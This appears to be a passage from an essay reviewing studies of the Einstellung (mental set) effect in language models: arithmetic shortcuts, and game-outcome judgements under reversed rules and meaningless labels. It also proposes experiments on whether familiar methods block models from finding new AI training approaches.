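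Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025), in *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, came closer to Luchins's design. They gave three models sums such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, where the solver can ignore the two sevens, with or without harder sums first. When reasoning aloud, the models took three steps in both cases, so the harder sums created no visible habit. The experiment used only six problems of each kind, and three of the twelve answers printed in the paper are wrong, such as 11 instead of 14 for 15 + 3 + 9 = 13 + ?. When GPT-4o reasoned aloud, it scored four out of six on the easier sums and five out of six on the harder ones, the same scores a perfect model would get if marked against those answers.

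*Beyond Perception Errors* (Alam, 2026) describes a larger, more recent test that resembles the bridge experiment. Alam gave 14 models that can read images the final positions of four simple games, including noughts and crosses, and asked who had won or lost. Some prompts reversed the usual rule, so that three in a row lost. Others replaced "winner" and "loser" with the meaningless labels "KAP" and "POM". Guessing would score 50%.

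| How the question described the result | Correct, usual rule | Correct, reversed rule |
|---|---|---|
| "Winner" and "loser" | 67.1% | 52.5% |
| Meaningless labels | 65.4% | 63.1% |
| The same labels, defined as good and bad outcomes | 66.2% | 53.5% |
| "Winner" and "loser", with written reasoning | 85.0% | 74.1% |
| Meaningless labels, with written reasoning | 84.8% | 84.1% |

The boards were identical under both rules, so the models' ability to read them can't explain the gap. If a model always applied the usual rule, every answer that was right under that rule would be wrong under the reversed one, and its two scores would add up to 100%. Molmo2-4B, a small model, came close, with 63.3% and 34.1%. GPT-5.2 scored 88.0% and 76.4%, so it followed the reversed rule most of the time but was less accurate under it. Stronger models have come out since.

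Changing the labels nearly removed the gap, which suggests that the word "winner" triggered the usual rule. Something similar might be worth trying with people, such as describing an unfamiliar AI system to safety researchers without calling it a language model. Further training on one rule made models worse at the other, while training on both gave better results across the two. That fits Dane's idea that a varied environment protects flexibility, though a network's training is only loosely comparable to a career.

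Choosing between two stated rules is still very different from finding a method that nobody has suggested. A closer test would be to have a model invent an AI training method that researchers had already found but the model had never seen.

A model might fail that test because it lacks the skill or budget to make a good approach work, even if it can generate many, rather than because of an Einstellung effect. To tell these explanations apart, experimenters could give the model the researchers' method. If a familiar idea had been blocking that method, providing it should remove most of the disadvantage, but a model that lacked skill would still fall short.

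Models have one advantage as experimental subjects. Luchins had to compare different people, because nobody can forget having practised the long method. An experimenter can restart the same model with no memory of its earlier attempts, letting it choose its approach in one run and forbidding the most familiar methods in another. If the model found the better method only when the familiar ones were forbidden, that would be good evidence of an Einstellung effect.
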